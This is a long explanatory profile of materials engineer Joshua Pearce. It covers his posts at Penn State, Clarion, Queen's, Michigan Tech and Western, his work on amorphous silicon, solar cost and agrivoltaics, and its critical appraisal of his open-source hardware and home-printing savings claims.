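# Joshua M. Pearce: From Solar Cells and Open Hardware to Feeding People After a Catastrophe

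## Who is Joshua Pearce, and where has he worked?

Joshua M. Pearce is a materials engineer at Western University in London, Ontario, where he holds a chair shared by the engineering faculty and the business school. He started in solar cells and has since also worked on the economics of solar power, laboratory equipment that scientists can build from free designs, machines that turn household plastic waste into new goods, and food for survivors of a global disaster.

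Pearce, a solar cell engineer, figures in debates about how to spend money on catastrophic risks because of his food research. He and David Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer, wrote *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2015), a book on how people could eat if crops failed worldwide. Denkenberger co-founded and directs a nonprofit that studies the problem, according to his biography on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with money and effort. Pearce later co-authored papers that compare this kind of preparation with spending on AI safety.

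His work draws on several fields, and a reader needs some vocabulary from each:

- Photovoltaics (PV): devices that turn sunlight directly into electricity; solar panels.
- Levelized cost of electricity (LCOE): the discounted lifetime cost of a power system divided by its discounted lifetime output. Discounting gives less weight to costs and output the further off they lie.
- Agrivoltaics: the use of the same land for solar panels and farming.
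- Open-source hardware: physical devices whose designers publish the plans, so that anyone may study, change, make and sell them.
- Open-source appropriate technology: freely shared designs that suit the needs, skills and materials of the community that uses them.
- RepRap: an open-source 3D printer that can print many of its own parts.
- Recyclebot: an open-source machine that turns waste plastic into filament, the plastic thread that feeds a 3D printer.
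- Distributed manufacturing: making goods near or at the place of use instead of in central factories.
- Global catastrophic risk: the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across the world.
- Resilient foods: foods that people could produce at scale after a disaster that cripples normal farming. The older name is "alternative foods".
- AGI safety: work to prevent catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human tasks at least as well as people.
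- ALLFED: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, Denkenberger's nonprofit, which dates from 2017.

Pearce uses "open source" in a stricter sense than many engineers do. In a September 2021 interview with Western News, his university's news service, he said that an open-source technology comes with a licence that "demands sharing of improvements". Many open licences let a company change a design without sharing the changes.

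### Penn State, Clarion and Queen's

Pearce earned a bachelor's in physics and chemistry and a doctorate in materials engineering at Pennsylvania State University, according to Western Engineering's profile of him, *Joshua M. Pearce*. Christopher Wronski supervised the doctorate, and the 2004 thesis was on light-induced defects in a cheap type of silicon solar cell. Pearce told Western News that he did his PhD on low-cost solar panels because a low-cost form of renewable energy looked to him like the answer to many of the world's problems.

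He then taught at Clarion University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor of physics. There he developed the first sustainability programme in the Pennsylvania State System of Higher Education and started Clarion's nanotechnology programme, according to Trellis' *Joshua Pearce*, a biography on a sustainability news site. Two shorter biographies, Ivey Business School's *Joshua Pearce* and OSHWA's *Joshua Pearce*, a mentor page from the Open Source Hardware Association, credit him with the sustainability programme but don't name the university, so readers may assume he did the work at Penn State. Penn State is not part of the State System, a group of state-owned universities to which Clarion belonged.

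From Clarion he moved to Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, where, according to Trellis, he held a joint appointment in environmental studies and in mechanical and materials engineering. He helped develop a graduate programme there in applied sustainability for engineers. He also led the Queen's Applied Sustainability Research Group, and continued to run it as an adjunct professor after leaving for the United States. He was at Clarion and Queen's for roughly the years between his thesis and 2011. Every full-time post he has held since Clarion has been shared between two departments.

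### Michigan Tech

Michigan Technological University is a public research university of about 7,500 students in Houghton, near Lake Superior. Western News reported that Pearce had spent ten years there when he left in 2021, so he arrived in about 2011. A conference biography, Open 2012's *Joshua Pearce*, lists him as an associate professor in both materials science and engineering and in electrical and computer engineering. By November 2018 he was a full professor in both.

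At Michigan Tech, he ran the Open Sustainability Technology Research Group and launched the Open Source Hardware Enterprise, a student venture, serving as its faculty adviser. Open hardware became a main line of his work during these years. By his account, this work began when he used a RepRap printer to make some of his own laboratory equipment. He then wrote a book on the method, and later founded *HardwareX* with the publisher Elsevier as a journal for scientific instruments with open designs.

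Pearce spent the 2017–2018 academic year in Finland as Fulbright-Aalto University Distinguished Chair. He wrote in an account for Fulbright Finland that he wanted to learn atomic layer deposition, a method of coating a surface one layer of atoms at a time, and to design a 3D-printable machine for it that would make better solar cells. His host was Hele Savin, whose group at Aalto University had used the method on record-breaking cells. They shared an office because space was short, and he watched how she ran a large group. Much of the year's output was groundwork for his experiments in Aalto's cleanroom. He and the group first had to establish which 3D-printed materials were compatible with the room and its chemicals, and they studied how much gas the coated prints gave off.

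During his year in Finland, Pearce also tried his hardware ideas outside his own institution. He taught a new course on open hardware for science, and many of his students left with tools for their own laboratories. He helped Savin's group build cheap micromanipulators (devices for positioning a probe precisely), which saved the group thousands of dollars. He then asked Aalto for data to see whether a whole country could make similar savings. In the resulting paper, he, Savin and three other Aalto researchers estimated that Finland's science funders could save millions of euros a year. Pearce says this work helped him get an endowed chair at home.

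Michigan Tech named Pearce, who gives his designs away, its first Richard Witte Endowed Professor of Materials Science and Engineering in November 2018. According to Michigan Tech's *Two New Endowed Professorships Appointed* (2018), Richard Witte, a 1950 graduate, had been vice president and chief patent counsel at Procter & Gamble. He and his wife Nancy established the endowment, and she completed it after his death in 2015.

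Stephen Kampe, who chaired the department, defended the choice by saying that two of Pearce's seemingly unrelated subjects, solar materials and 3D printing, could together give poorly served rural regions a cheap way to make goods for themselves. Pearce said that the innovations he was proudest of had begun as exploratory experiments without funding. He added that his interests often lay outside his formal training, and that this breadth and open collaboration let him "innovate much faster than specialists in silos". The food research fits that description well, since none of his degrees is in agriculture, nutrition or disaster planning. He did not mention that someone with a specialist's training still has to check the results of such fast work.

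Pearce has also been a visiting professor at the Université de Lorraine in France. The Équipe de Recherche sur les Processus Innovatifs, a research team that studies innovation processes, hosted him there.

### Western and the Thompson Chair

In the fall of 2021 Pearce returned to Ontario as the John M. Thompson Chair in Information Technology and Innovation at Western. John Thompson, a 1966 engineering graduate, and Melinda Thompson, a 1964 arts graduate, paid for the chair together with the university. John Thompson became president and chief executive of IBM Canada in 1986 and later vice-chairman of IBM's board. He chaired the board of the Toronto-Dominion Bank from 2003 to 2011 and was Western's chancellor for part of that time.

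The chair is based in the Thompson Centre for Engineering Leadership and Innovation and includes duties there and at the Ivey Business School, where Pearce is a professor of entrepreneurship and sustainability. He does his engineering research in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. In the Western News interview, he said the job brings engineering and business together, with open-source technology as the "lever" that gets things done fast. He said he finds collaborators easily because all his work is free for others to use. He hoped to build a campus where anyone with an idea for a product could make a prototype and find out whether it was worth turning into a business.

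Pearce took the post because of the chair itself, which he said gave him "the opportunity, and really the mandate" to make Western dominant in open-source innovation. His argument that this was worth achieving relied largely on software. He said that nine in ten of the Fortune Global 500 companies used open-source technology, as did all supercomputers and 82 per cent of smartphones. He estimated that open hardware was about 15 years behind. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because making another copy of a machine takes materials, tools and somebody's time, while copying a program costs almost nothing. Pearce acknowledged that a business built on open designs is "not as straightforward" as a conventional one, and said that the extra cleverness it needs is the fun part.

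His research group at Western is called Free Appropriate Sustainability Technology, or FAST. Its home page, *Free Appropriate Sustainability Technology (FAST) Research Group*, lists solar photovoltaics, open-source hardware, open-source appropriate technology, and distributed recycling and additive manufacturing. The last of these means turning waste plastic into 3D-printed products in the community, or even the home, where it was thrown out. Most of these topics would also have fit his work at Michigan Tech, but the names of his three groups shift in emphasis from "applied" sustainability at Queen's to "open" at Michigan Tech and "free" at Western.

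He brought the same preference for practical work to his teaching. His courses have projects instead of exams, and each project has to improve the world in a specific way that students can measure.

### His roles in late 2026

Pearce still holds the Thompson Chair, directs FAST, and keeps his appointments at Ivey and in electrical and computer engineering. The Canadian site Be Giant identified him as the holder of the chair on 4 November 2026 in *What happens when floating solar panels meet a Canadian winter?*, a story about a solar array that his former doctoral student Koami Soulemane Hayibo kept afloat on an Ontario pond through the winter of 2024–2025. Some of Pearce's current work is medical. In April, Western Engineering (2026) listed him among the researchers on a project, led by the audiologist Susan Scollie, that will use AI and 3D printing to make custom earmolds for children with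 hearing aids.

The Canadian Academy of Engineering, a national body that elects engineers for their contributions to the country, made Pearce one of its 49 new Fellows in 2024. In its announcement, Western Engineering credited him with more than 400 publications and 27,000 citations, and described him as the founder of two fields, open-source hardware for science and distributed recycling and additive manufacturing. A university's announcement about its own professor is poor evidence for such a large claim. Both fields rely heavily on the RepRap printer, and Pearce says he came to RepRap as a user.

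He remains an editor of *HardwareX*, apparently sharing the top position. His profiles at Ivey and Western Engineering list him as editor-in-chief, as does an *Author Biographies* page from the publisher MDPI, which dates from 2024 or later because it mentions the Academy fellowship. But the journal's own podcast, which should be the most reliable source, introduces him as co-editor-in-chief. It is less clear whether he still edits MDPI's engineering journal *Designs*. *Prof. Dr. Joshua M. Pearce Appointed Editor-in-Chief of Designs* (2022) announced his appointment in January 2022, but the later MDPI biography lists only *HardwareX*.

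This official record contains little about food after a catastrophe. The announcement of his Academy fellowship does not mention it, and the Ivey and Western Engineering profiles list three of his books but not the one with Denkenberger. *Joshua Pearce*, the profile at Western Space, the university's space institute, includes it as research on "alternative foods" for space and for remote regions where conventional farming is impossible. Western gave the subject more attention on 4 November 2026, when Western Engineering introduced Denkenberger as the university's newest Thompson Fellow with an article on how engineers might help feed the world if something blocked the sunlight for years.

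## What has he contributed to solar power?

Pearce's doctoral work at Penn State examined a cheap solar material that loses part of its output when exposed to sunlight. David Staebler and Pearce's adviser, Wronski, had discovered the problem in the 1970s. Pearce later studied the price of solar electricity, and then where people could put the panels.

### Silicon that sunlight damages

Most solar cells are slices of crystalline silicon. The atoms in amorphous silicon have no long-range order, which makes the material absorb light so strongly that a film less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick can replace a wafer hundreds of times thicker. Manufacturers grow the film from a gas, silane, onto glass, metal or plastic. Some silicon atoms in the film are missing a bond to a neighbour. These "dangling bonds" trap electric charge, but hydrogen from the silane fills most of them.

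Light undoes part of this repair, a process called the Staebler-Wronski effect. When an electron knocked loose by light falls back, it releases energy that can create new dangling bonds, though physicists still dispute the exact steps. A typical cell loses 10 to 30% of its efficiency in its first six months and then levels off. Heating the cell above about 150°C reverses the damage.

One remedy is to mix extra hydrogen into the silane. An earlier paper from Wronski's group, *Impact of Hydrogen Dilution on the Properties and Light Induced Changes*, reported that films and cells grown this way were more stable under light. The hydrogen seems to help the silicon network become more ordered, but too much of it causes tiny crystals to form. Protocrystalline silicon is the material grown just short of that point.

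Pearce helped map where that point lies. In *Stable a-Si:H-Based Multijunction Solar Cells with Guidance from Real-Time Optics*, Wronski, Collins and colleagues (2002) bounced polarised light off growing films and recorded the thickness at which crystals appeared for each ratio of hydrogen to silane. Near 10 to 1, the film stayed smooth and amorphous. At 20 to 1, crystals appeared after about 100 nanometres, a quarter of the thickness of a typical test cell.

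The group then built three cells to test how crossing the boundary would affect performance. The first was amorphous throughout, the second changed from amorphous to microcrystalline partway through, and the third was almost entirely microcrystalline. Voltage fell from the first cell to the third, and so did the fill factor, which is a cell's maximum power divided by the product of its open-circuit voltage and short-circuit current. So extra hydrogen helps only up to a limit, which shifts with the film's thickness and the surface underneath.

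To study damage from light, Pearce and his colleagues heated cells and films at 170°C for four hours to reset them, then exposed them to light as strong as full sun. At 25°C, the cells reached a stable degraded state after 100 hours. Their fill factor fell in step with a measure of how far charge travels through the film before it is lost, but it didn't track the film's absorption of low-energy light, the usual gauge of dangling bonds. A single kind of defect could not explain both results, and they identified two kinds, at different energies, in *Light-induced defect states in hydrogenated amorphous silicon* (2003). Pearce's thesis dealt with how to control them. The 2002 report also warned that the common shortcut of testing under very intense light was irrelevant to the state a cell reaches in normal sun.

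The same report describes a manufacturing problem with protocrystalline silicon. The best films grew at about half an ångström (a twentieth of a nanometre) per second, so a 400-nanometre layer took more than two hours. When the researchers raised the power to grow films six times faster, the range of conditions that produced good material disappeared. Higher gas pressure with still more hydrogen looked like a way around this.

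Years later Pearce tried using heat to reverse the damage. Rooftop collectors that produce both electricity and hot water get very hot when the water stops flowing. In *Effects on Amorphous Silicon Photovoltaic Performance from High-temperature Annealing Pulses*, Pathak, Pearce and Harrison (2012) imitated this by heating cells to 100°C for one hour in every twelve and keeping them at 50°C otherwise. These cells produced 10.6% more energy than cells kept at 50°C throughout. That is a good result for these hybrid collectors, but ordinary panels have no such source of heat.

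By then amorphous silicon was losing the market. One older report published by NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, lists 9.2% as the best stable efficiency for a simple amorphous cell, a world record at the time, for a cell a quarter of a square centimetre in area. Commercial crystalline panels now reach just under 25%, up from about 17% ten years ago, according to Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, a survey from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems. REGlobal's *Photovoltaics market trends report* puts crystalline silicon wafers at about 98% of production in 2024, which leaves about 2% for all thin films, including amorphous silicon. Pearce was right that solar power would become cheap, but he had picked amorphous silicon, and crystalline silicon took the market.

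### What a kilowatt-hour costs

Pearce's best-known work on solar economics dates from his time at Queen's. In *A review of solar photovoltaic levelized cost of electricity* (2011), Branker, Pathak and Pearce examined why published estimates of the cost of solar power contradicted one another. They blamed missing or unjustified assumptions and offered a template for reporting the calculation properly. In pv magazine's *PV cheaper than reported* (2011), Pearce said more bluntly that most earlier analyses were incorrect.

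Written as a formula, the levelized cost is:

LCOE = [I + Σ Mₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ [Σ Eₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ]

Here I is the upfront cost, Mₜ is the upkeep cost in year t, Eₜ is the electricity produced that year, and r is the discount rate, which reflects the interest a lender charges or the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. The sums run over the life of the system.

Suppose a $10,000 system needs $100 of upkeep a year and produces 6,000 kWh a year for 25 years, ignoring ageing and taxes.

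| Discount rate | Discounted cost | Discounted output | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,500 | 150,000 kWh | 8.3 cents |
| 5% | $11,409 | 84,564 kWh | 13.5 cents |
| 8% | $11,067 | 64,049 kWh | 17.3 cents |
| 10% | $10,908 | 54,462 kWh | 20.0 cents |

The panels are the same in every row. Nearly all of the money is spent on the first day, but the electricity is produced over decades, so a higher discount rate reduces the present value of the output far more than that of the cost. Two analysts with identical equipment can therefore disagree by half or more about the cost of its electricity. The spread of rates is realistic, since *The Economics of Clean Generation*, a set of course notes, gives 6 to 10% as typical for large renewable projects in Canada.

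Solar reaches "grid parity" when its levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) is comparable with the price of conventional electricity from the grid. Branker, Pathak and Pearce concluded that, with favourable financing, solar had already reached grid parity in specific locations, and they expected it to do so in more places as its costs fell and grid prices rose. pv magazine reported the finding more broadly, as applying to "many parts of the world".

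Solar costs have fallen since then. Philipps and Warmuth put the typical LCOE of a large solar plant at about 4 euro cents per kWh worldwide, and say that panel prices drop by about 27% each time cumulative production doubles. Solar has more trouble competing in British Columbia, where hydroelectric power is cheap. Even there, Yidana, Drew and colleagues found in 2026 that a 153-kilowatt rooftop system could match grid prices, at 9.25 cents per kWh without subsidy. That result depends heavily on the building using 99% of the output itself, because each kilowatt-hour it used replaced one that the owner would have bought at the retail price.

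The main objection is that LCOE ignores when the electricity arrives. It counts a kilowatt-hour at noon in June the same as one on a January evening, and an Ontario grid needs both. *Renewables-Based Distributed Energy* (2018), a study hosted by Canada's nuclear industry association, put the cost of a solar-based local system in Ontario at 27 cents per kWh, including gas backup. The association has an interest in that answer, and the estimate is eight years old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the source. The engineering firm Hatch, also writing about Ontario, says in *Beyond Levelized Cost of Electricity (LCOE)* (2026) that LCOE is useful but can't capture everything a power source does for the grid.

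Philipps and Warmuth reply that solar and wind are now the cheapest sources of electricity, even with batteries that let them supply it around the clock. Batteries solve the problem of nights much better than that of winter, because a battery that stores midday solar power for the evening earns back part of its cost every day, while one that stores July's surplus for January does so only once a year. The 2011 review showed that solar could compete on price to supply an additional kilowatt-hour in some places, but not that a northern grid could run on solar at that price.

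Pearce has also tried to lower the upfront cost, the first term in the formula, by helping people build solar systems themselves. *To Catch the Sun* (2021), which he wrote with Lonny Grafman, founder of the sustainability wiki Appropedia, combines stories of communities that built small solar systems with instructions for building one. The e-book is free. Pearce told Western News that a crowdfunding campaign for printed copies had far exceeded its goal, and that the proceeds would keep the information free and up to date.

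### Panels on farmland

Large solar farms need land, and much of the flat, open land near power lines is farmland. Since moving to Western, Pearce has worked on agrivoltaics, which uses the same land for crops and solar panels. In *How shading crops with solar panels can improve farming* (The Conversation, 2023), he argued that many crops grow better with some shade.

His most quoted number comes from *The Agrivoltaic Potential of Canada*, a 2023 paper with Jamil and Bonnington. They calculated that agrivoltaics on 1% of Canada's agricultural land could supply a quarter of the country's electricity with upright panels, and more than a third with panels that turn to follow the sun. They combined maps of farmland in each province with simulations of the two designs, both of which leave room for ordinary field crops.

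Other accounts change the claim. Some headlines replaced "electricity" with "energy", which is wrong by a wide margin, because most of the energy Canadians use is fuel for vehicles, heating and industry. In an article that EMSNow ran as *‘Agrivoltaics’ can both power AI data centres and increase food production*, Pearce wrote that less than 1% of the land could eliminate the need for fossil fuels on the grid. This is compatible with the paper on an annual basis, because fossil fuels supply only about a fifth of Canada's electricity and upright panels would provide a quarter. An Ivey Business School summary of his group's survey work refers to 1% of the agrivoltaic *potential*, which is a different quantity.

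The paper's figure is weak because it relies on yearly totals. Fossil plants run on winter nights and are concentrated in a few provinces, so panels could match their annual output and still leave Alberta short of power in January. Closing the plants would require storage, long power lines or hydro reservoirs that hold back water while the sun shines. The figure is best read as an estimate of how little land the panels would need, and that estimate looks sound. Ivey Business School's *Are solar farms the answer to feeding the world* (2022) reports that a speaker at a 2022 conference put the land needed for all of Canada's electricity at 4% of farmland, which is what the upright design implies.

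Row spacing determines how much light reaches the crop. In pv magazine's *What crops fit with vertical agrivoltaics* (2024), Uzair Jamil, a doctoral student at Western, described a study of two-sided upright panels in London, Calgary and Winnipeg. The rows stood half a metre off the ground and just over three metres high, with one side facing east and the other west. The team modelled electricity output and ground-level sunlight for three row spacings. Panels facing this way produce the most electricity in the morning and late afternoon, when ordinary south-facing arrays produce less, so they help match supply to demand over the day but do little to match it across seasons.

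There is less evidence on the crops. Jamil has run field trials on lettuce, strawberries and amaranth, according to Ivey Business School, and has built an "agrotunnel", an indoor growing space powered by agrivoltaics. Lettuce is well suited to shade, but most of Canada's farmland grows grain, oilseeds and hay. Good results with salad greens are little evidence of how wheat would grow under solar panels.

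Land-use rules are another obstacle. Ontario restricts large solar projects on its best farmland and bans them in the Greenbelt, a protected zone around Toronto. In *Agrivoltaics in Ontario Canada*, Pearce (2022) called such restrictions well-intentioned but obsolete, since a field can now produce both food and power. "Obsolete" goes too far, because the rules exist to prevent landowners from letting farming lapse when they may earn more from panels than from crops. If the province made an exception for agrivoltaics, it would still have to check that somebody was farming. Pearce is more cautious about money. He expects the revenue to justify the capital cost per acre, but concedes that this cost is far higher than farmers are used to and says they will need new kinds of financing and partners.

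Public opinion seems to be a smaller problem. In a national survey by his group, 85.8% of Canadians supported agrivoltaics, as pv magazine's *Survey finds 85.8% of Canadians support agrivoltaics* (2026) reported. Support varied by province and design, and it is easier to support the idea in a survey than to accept a three-metre row of panels next door. The researchers attributed most of the opposition to misconceptions or resistance to change. That explanation warrants some caution because Jamil, the corresponding author, is also the founding director of Agrivoltaics Canada, a group that connects industry with academics.

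### Panels on water

Floating solar panels don't compete for land. Pearce's version uses thin, flexible panels on foam slabs, without the metal and concrete that hold up most solar arrays. The water cools the panels, which makes them more efficient, and the panels slow evaporation. In 2021 he predicted that this would be the greenest form of solar electricity yet if outdoor tests at Western went as planned.

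Ice is a problem for floating solar panels in Canada. Earlier attempts to keep the water around panels open with heaters or propellers used too much energy and disturbed wildlife. Hayibo, Pearce and Md Motakabbir Rahman instead used an aquarium-style bubbler for their array on the Ontario pond during a harsh winter, and published the results in June 2026. Air from submerged tubes carried warmer water up from the bottom and stirred the surface. The team tried bubbling on demand, bubbling continuously whenever there was ice, and extending the bubblers across the whole array. All three methods interfered with the ice and used between 0.02% and 14.5% of the electricity the panels produced.

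Be Giant reported that the panels produced "seven kilowatts of energy", enough for a big house all year. A kilowatt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and an array of that size reaches seven kilowatts only in strong sun. Over a year in southern Ontario it might produce 7,000 or 8,000 kWh, enough for a modest house without electric heating. Even with a bubbler, output would fall in winter because the days are short and flat panels catch less of the low sun than tilted ones.

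The experiment covered about 45 square metres, or 3% of one pond, for one winter. Engineers generally advise covering no more than half of a body of water so that light still reaches the life below. Large floating arrays can also lower oxygen levels and take habitat from aquatic species. Hayibo's team plans to track the fish with underwater cameras. The design can't handle high waves, and flexible panels cost more than glass ones, though Pearce says the foam is "almost free" compared with ordinary supports. Hayibo next wants to test the system under different freezing conditions in a controlled setting, making them harsher until it fails.

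## Why did he turn to open-source hardware, and how large are the savings?

Pearce's solar research led him to open-source hardware. His laboratory at Michigan Tech used a lab jack, a small adjustable platform, to raise solar materials into a beam of light, and he received a quote of $950 for one. He and his students designed their own and made it with a RepRap 3D printer, plastic filament and a few nuts and bolts. He said in Scientific American's *Science for All* that it cost less than $5, while *Do It Yourself and Save*, a 2012 Michigan Tech news release, puts the cost at under a dollar. He told Western News that his first attempts worked so well that he "ended up jumping in with both feet", and that open designs generally cut the cost of laboratory equipment by about 90%.

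Comparing with the $950 quote exaggerates the saving, because Pearce says much cheaper lab jacks are on sale. He wanted one he could customise, and after he posted his design on Thingiverse, a website for sharing printable objects, other people improved it. A maker in Finland suggested a better way to assemble it, a French scientist cut the number of parts that a printer couldn't make, and a Seattle company posted a version that comes off the printer already assembled. More than 3,700 people had downloaded the design by then.

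### From a shared file to a working instrument

The designer of an open instrument publishes a parts list, wiring diagrams, assembly instructions and computer models of the printed parts. A builder downloads the models and opens them in "slicing" software, which divides each shape into thin layers and works out the printer's path. The printer lays down melted plastic one layer at a time. It can't make motors, lenses or bearings, so the builder buys those.

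Many designs also use an Arduino, an open-source circuit board that reads sensors and drives motors. It cost about $35 in 2012, and plug-in boards add functions such as measuring acidity. After wiring the parts together and loading the software, the builder still has to calibrate the instrument. For example, Pearce's open-source colorimeter, which measures how much light a liquid absorbs, costs under $50 to build, against more than $2,000 for similar handheld tools, but its readings are useful only after somebody has checked them against samples of known concentration.

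The last two steps of Pearce's design procedure in *5 keys to building open hardware* are to put the files online under a stated licence and then "share aggressively". He favours licences that require people to share their improvements. These are harder to enforce for hardware than for software, because copyright protects the drawings but usually not a working object made from them.

### The argument for open designs

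Pearce argued in *Building research equipment with free, open-source hardware* (Science, 2012) that free software, 3D printers and cheap controllers had together made it practical for scientists to build their own equipment. Money once spent on instruments could pay for graduate students instead.

Two months later, in the Nature article *Physics: Make nanotechnology research open-source* (2012), he called for a moratorium on patents in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Open-source nanotechnology* (2013), Pearce blamed technical complexity and bureaucratic mistakes for a "dense patent thicket" of overlapping claims. According to *Nanotechnology*, Mapping Ignorance's independent summary of the argument, patents already cover much of the field's basic science, so a company with a new product has to search a huge number of earlier patents and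 buy licences before it can sell anything.

The patent argument is harder to defend than the one about laboratory tools. Unlike a lab jack, a new nanomaterial may need a factory and safety trials, and a company may not pay for them if competitors can copy the result immediately.

Pearce turned the Science article into a manual, *Open-Source Lab* (2013), with chapters on licences, controllers and the RepRap. Elsevier sells the book under ordinary copyright, so it is not itself open source. HardwareX, which began publishing in 2017, gave designers academic credit for their work by letting them publish an instrument as a peer-reviewed article. The journal requires an open licence and a calculation of what the device costs to build. Its impact factor for 2025 was 1.9, so its recent articles drew about two citations each that year.

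### What the 87% counts

The early savings of 90% or more might have come from easy targets, as Pearce recognised. To test this, Pearce (2020), in *Economic savings for scientific free and open source technology*, reviewed 119 articles, 86 from HardwareX and 33 from a collection hosted by the publisher PLOS. For each device with a commercial equivalent he calculated:

Saving = (P − O) ÷ P

Here P is the price of the commercial product and O is the cost of materials for the open-source version. The average saving was 87%. It was 89% for devices that used an Arduino, 92% for those with 3D-printed parts and 94% for those with both.

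These averages exclude most of the 119 devices, because only about 45 (37.8%) had a commercial price for comparison. The designers supplied those prices, and they had some reason to choose expensive products. One entry compares a $49 syringe pump for a 3D printer with a $200,000 product. Another lists a wildlife sound recorder at $50 to build and $50 to buy but gives no percentage saving, and Pearce appears to have left it out of the average. Counting it as zero would lower the overall average by about two percentage points.

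Pearce published the review in HardwareX, a journal he founded, and drew most of his sample from it. He acknowledged that the sample might favour devices that suit open designs. He found that the average saving was falling by 1.4 percentage points a year, but warned against extrapolating that trend. His finding that published open designs usually cost much less in materials looks secure, but a laboratory can't use the review to predict what it would save on the next instrument it needs.

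The formula leaves out labour, and the commercial price often includes assembly and a warranty. Most of the designers had checked that their devices worked, but not how long they lasted. Pearce called for studies of whether home-built machines fail more often than commercial ones.

Pearce mainly replies that labour often costs a scientist nothing, because students can build equipment as part of their training, unpaid interns can help, and a department secretary can run a printer between other tasks. That is true of the scientist's budget, but the university still pays the secretary, and the interns could spend their time on something else. Pearce concedes that a laboratory may lose money if a well-paid researcher builds a complicated tool that factories already mass-produce.

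His better evidence includes the cost of labour and concerns a nutating mixer, a tilting platform that keeps liquid samples moving. Sourcing, printing and assembling the open version takes about an hour, and it costs less than even the cheapest commercial mixer unless that hour of labour costs more than $250. However, a mixer needs little calibration, so the result is weaker evidence for savings on measuring instruments.

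### How reuse changes the sum

Suppose a laboratory builds a $1,000 instrument from $100 of parts. By Pearce's formula, it saves $900. If the first builder spends 30 hours on it at $30 an hour, labour cancels the whole saving. Later builders can work from tested plans, and the table assumes they need six hours.

| Builder | Parts | Hours | Labour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | 30 | $900 | $0 |
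| Later, with tested plans | $100 | 6 | $180 | $720 |
| Later, with 20 more hours of calibration and repairs | $100 | 26 | $780 | $120 |

If 99 other laboratories each build the instrument in six hours, they save $71,280 in total, even though the first laboratory saved nothing. This is Pearce's strongest economic argument, and it explains why he wants public funders to pay for designs. In an article for the US National Academy of Engineering, he acknowledged that building equipment largely from scratch can take an enormous amount of staff time. Sharing a design spreads that time across many laboratories, but each new builder still has to calibrate the instrument.

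Pearce (2015), in *Return on investment for open source scientific hardware development*, applied this reasoning to a syringe pump, a device that pushes out liquid at a controlled rate. He calculated that its funders earned a return of hundreds to thousands of percent within a few months. 3D Printing Industry, a trade news site, reported that savings from the design could eventually pass $800 million, depending on the assumptions. Such totals may be too high, because someone who downloads a design may never build it, or may never have intended to buy the commercial product.

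Pearce has a good answer to part of this objection. He describes a cancer researcher who discovers halfway through a grant that she needs a $20,000 controller for liquid in tiny channels. She can't afford it, but she can build an open version with about $2,000 from her supplies budget. The open version lets her do an experiment that she couldn't otherwise have done, but it doesn't save her money, since she would never have bought the commercial one.

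### Printing household goods

The same reasoning led Pearce to distributed manufacturing. Wittbrodt, Glover, Pearce and colleagues (2013) chose 20 household products with free designs and compared the cost of printing them with the lowest and highest prices online, excluding shipping. According to Michigan Tech's *Make It Yourself and Save—a Lot—with 3D Printers*, the 20 items cost between $312 and $1,944 to buy and $18 to make. A family that printed just those 20 items each year would recover the price of a $575 printer kit in four months to two years.

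Petersen and Pearce (2017), in *Emergence of Home Manufacturing in the Developed World*, repeated the exercise with 26 objects and a more expensive printer. They assumed that a household would print one object a week, a rate that Michigan Tech's *Just Press Print* (2017) calls conservative. If the printed objects replaced the most expensive shop versions, the household would be $1,465 ahead after a year. If they replaced the cheapest, it would still be $210 behind after two years and would break even in the third.

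The high estimate depends heavily on a few prices. One torque wrench nozzle, listed at anywhere from $4.20 to $419.58, makes up 30% of the total cost of buying all 26 objects at their highest prices. The low estimate is more useful, because a family trying to save money would look for the cheapest version. On that basis each printed object saves about $10 on average, and 20 minutes of work valued at $30 an hour would cancel that saving. Neither estimate accounts for a household printing things it would never have bought.

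Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, calls claims that a home printer can pay for itself "wildly optimistic". It argues that printing is a skill, since owners have to learn the software, maintain the machine and work out why prints fail. Pearce replies that choosing a ready-made design takes about as long as shopping online, and that the printer then runs unattended. He told 3D Printing Industry that "more or less every adult" could use one. He is right that printing time isn't labour, but the blog objects to the time people spend learning and fixing things.

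If one print in five failed, the 26 objects would cost only about $5 more in plastic and electricity, but the printing time would rise from 100 hours to 125. Safety matters more for some of the objects, such as the seatbelt guide. A price comparison can't show that a printed guide is as safe as one from a shop.

### Recycled plastic and molten steel

Filament is the main running cost of a 3D printer, and the recyclebot is meant to reduce it. A user shreds plastic waste such as milk jugs and feeds it into the machine, which melts it and pushes it out through a nozzle as a thread. Students at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand built the first one, a hand-powered machine whose filament was too poor for printing. Pearce's groups at Queen's and Michigan Tech developed versions that produced usable filament.

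In 2014 Pearce said that using recycled plastic cut the cost of filament to 10 cents a kilogram, when shops charged $36 to $50. Ten cents can't cover the machine or the time it takes to collect, clean and shred the plastic. Pearce's 2020 review lists the materials for a later recyclebot at $671, compared with $6,000 for a commercial equivalent. The running costs in the 2017 household study imply that bought filament then cost about $24 a kilogram, so the owner of a $671 machine would have to make about 28 kilograms to recover its price. A household printing one object a week, at the weights in that study, would take about 19 years to use that much filament. A school or workshop could use it far sooner, so sharing a recyclebot makes much better economic sense than having one in every home.

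The environmental gain also depends on where people live. Michigan Tech (2014) reported that in cities, where plastic doesn't travel far for ordinary recycling, recycling it at home saves only about 3% of the energy. In small towns like Houghton, the saving can reach 80%.

The group's metal printer uses steel instead of plastic. In *A low-cost open-source metal 3-D printer*, Anzalone, Zhang and colleagues (2013) combined a commercial welder with the moving platform of a RepRap, so that the welder builds up an object in thin layers. The parts list in RepRap's *Open-source metal 3-D printer* totals $1,194.13, including $836 for the welder. The list includes a recycled power supply but excludes protective clothing, fire protection and labour for the build, which takes about a day.

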